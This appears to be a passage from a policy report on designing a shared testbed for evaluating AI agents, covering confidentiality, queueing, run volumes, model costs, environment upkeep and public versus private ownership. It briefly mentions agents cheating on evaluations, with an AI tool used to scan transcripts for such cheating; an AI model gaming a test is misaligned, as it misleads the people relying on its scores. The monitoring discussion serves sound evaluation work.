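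A central facility can keep its tests secret from the public more easily than from the developers whose agents it tests. If a model runs on its developer's computers, everything the agent reads during a test goes there too, such as the contents of the accounts mailbox in a secret copy of an office. After a few hundred runs, the developer could reconstruct most of the office. The testbed could forbid developers to keep these records, or run the model on its own computers if the developer agreed to hand it over. According to Executive Gov, CAISI began working with the nonprofit OpenMined in March 2026 on ways to evaluate AI while keeping data confidential, and an agent testbed would need similar methods.

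Published environments are the easiest for outsiders to check. A critic can download a simulated office, find that the fraudulent invoice has an obvious spelling mistake, correct it and rerun the test. Results from different laboratories may still differ because one gave the agent more time or used a newer browser. A shared platform can keep these details the same for everyone, provided it keeps old versions available. A central facility can also control them, but its users have to trust that its operators have done so.

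The main weakness of published environments is upkeep. Researchers usually get credit for releasing a new environment and much less for updating an old one, so a popular simulated office may still have its 2026 mail program in 2030. A government could pay a small team to maintain the best environments, which would cost less than running a facility because users would supply the computers. But published tests would probably need replacing more often than a facility's, since developers can practise on them.

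Small groups may struggle to use a staffed facility even if it is free. The US Army's new policy for its physical test ranges is a useful precedent. Military Times' *Army opens test ranges to private industry* (2026) reports that companies can now request time at five sites, mostly to test drones, without a government contract. But the Army doesn't guarantee a place or a date, so a small company may still have to wait.

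A shared platform can also leave small groups waiting if it serves users in the order they submit runs. If the platform handles 800 runs a week and a large developer submits 8,000 at once, a student who submits 200 runs the next day has to wait about ten weeks. Giving each user a share of the weekly capacity would let the student finish within days and delay the developer only slightly.

### What 40,000 runs a year would require

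Suppose five developers each submit four models a year to a testbed with 20 environments. If each model runs 100 times in each environment, the testbed has to handle 40,000 runs a year. The early National Cyber Range, by comparison, hosted about 30 staffed events a year.

A run and an event are different units, so the testbed would not have to do 1,300 times as much work. An event covers everything from planning to clean-up, while a run is one agent's single attempt in an environment that already exists. One event could contain hundreds of runs if staff only had to restore a saved starting point between them.

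The number of designs people have to make is a better comparison. If designers build each of the 20 environments once and every model uses them, the testbed needs 20 designs, fewer than the range's 30 events. If staff prepared each of the 400 pairs separately, they would have 13 times as many preparation jobs as the range's staff. If every run needed a week of one person's time, the testbed would need more than 900 full-time staff.

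This many runs are affordable only if an ordinary run takes almost no staff time. At 40,000 runs a year, a new one starts every 13 minutes, day and night, and even ten minutes of staff time for each would take about four full-time people. Software therefore has to build the environment, check that it works, start the agent, stop it at the limit, save the records, score the result and wipe the machines.

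Software also has to read most of the records. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that checking only whether an agent booked the right flight can hide a huge mistake along the way. Testers therefore have to look at all the agent's steps, but nobody can read 40,000 long transcripts. CAISI used an AI tool to search its old transcripts for cheating. A testbed could do the same and have people check the transcripts the tool flags. They could also check a random sample of the rest to estimate how much the tool misses.

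Faults will still take up staff time. An infrastructure fault cut short one of AISI's 24 runs with the two Astra models on Zero Energy. At that rate, the testbed would have more than four failed runs a day. Staff have to find out whether the agent or the testbed caused each failure, because repeating only the runs that went badly for an agent would inflate its score.

The number of machines depends mainly on how long a run takes. Five copies of an environment running all year would be enough if each run took an hour, but the testbed would need about 70 if each took 15.4 hours, the median for successful runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. At 20 machines per copy, 70 copies would require 1,400 machines.

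Model fees could be a larger expense. At the $85 that AISI estimated for a long attempt with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, 40,000 runs would cost $3.4 million, about a third of CAISI's annual budget. Developers could reduce this by supplying their own computing, and testers could do fewer runs. Going from 100 runs to 25 would cut the cost by three quarters, but with a success rate near 50%, it would widen the 95% margin of error from about 10 percentage points to about 20. That may be precise enough to identify a very weak agent, but not to choose between two good ones.

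Designing the environments is probably the hardest part to speed up. AISI took five months to build Zero Energy. If 20 environments each took a team that long, and the best agents mastered them all within a year, the testbed would need more than eight teams constantly building replacements. Simpler office tasks should take less time, and designers can reuse parts. Automating the runs does little to reduce the design work and may even increase it, because developers who can test cheaply will probably master each environment sooner.

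### Should the owner be public or private?

Private companies already sell much of what a testbed would need for security tests. SpecterOps offers dozens of ready-made scenarios and builds others to order. BetaNews' *New AI cyber range launches to test autonomous AI agents* describes a Hack The Box range for companies, security providers and governments, with thousands of targets that change over time. Help Net Security's *Cloud Range lets SOCs benchmark AI agents against human defenders* (2026) describes another, where customers can compare AI agents with human staff in a copy of a security team's workplace.

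These announcements show what the companies offer but are poor evidence of how well it works. SpecterOps still says that current models struggle with long attacks on company networks, but the Astra models' results on Zero Energy have made that claim out of date. All three products are also for cybersecurity, so a firm that wants to test an agent on a month of invoices couldn't use them.

The best argument for private provision is speed. Hack The Box announced its range in late 2025, before the deadline for the Pentagon to set up its sandbox task force. A company can hire designers at market pay, buy computers without public bidding and drop a product that nobody wants. Competing companies may also build more varied environments than one government office would. A public testbed that gave everything away could drive out companies that were doing the job well.

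Private testers that rely on AI developers for income have reason to avoid upsetting them, though, and developers can limit an outside tester's access or stop using its services. SpecterOps calls its ranges neutral, but customers can't easily check this. Private services can also shut down, as when Hack The Box closed the platform that researchers had used for contests between AI attackers and defenders.

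A public owner should offer more neutrality and continuity, and it can use secret knowledge of how foreign governments attack networks. DETERLab served researchers for about two decades before its operators moved them to a successor, which is encouraging evidence of continuity. CAISI's recent history is less encouraging. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement left after a few months. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that politics will influence the findings, while others think the connection could bring more money and attention. Either way, public ownership doesn't make a testbed neutral if officials can stop it from publishing.

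The government's secret knowledge of threats is a stronger argument for public ownership, because companies can't easily get it elsewhere. But that knowledge is useful mainly for tests of hacking and weapons. Testing an agent that handles invoices requires knowledge of fraud and accounting, and banks and auditors probably know more about those than the NSA does.

Splitting the work between several bodies could make a public testbed more trustworthy. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard for the government's hacking tests and decides which models meet it. Liu wants federally funded research centres to act as independent assessors, and suggests MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute among others. These centres have secure buildings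 and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. They do depend on the government, so they would be less independent of the Pentagon than of companies like OpenAI. Adding an assessor would also take time, but Liu considers the delay manageable.

Public bodies and companies already build tests together. SpecterOps helped build AISI's ranges, and Scale built the chemistry test with CAISI. This lets a public owner gain some of the companies' speed while keeping control of who may use the tests and what it publishes. The public owner would still need to obtain the source code to avoid becoming dependent on one supplier, as the Army was with the National Cyber Range.
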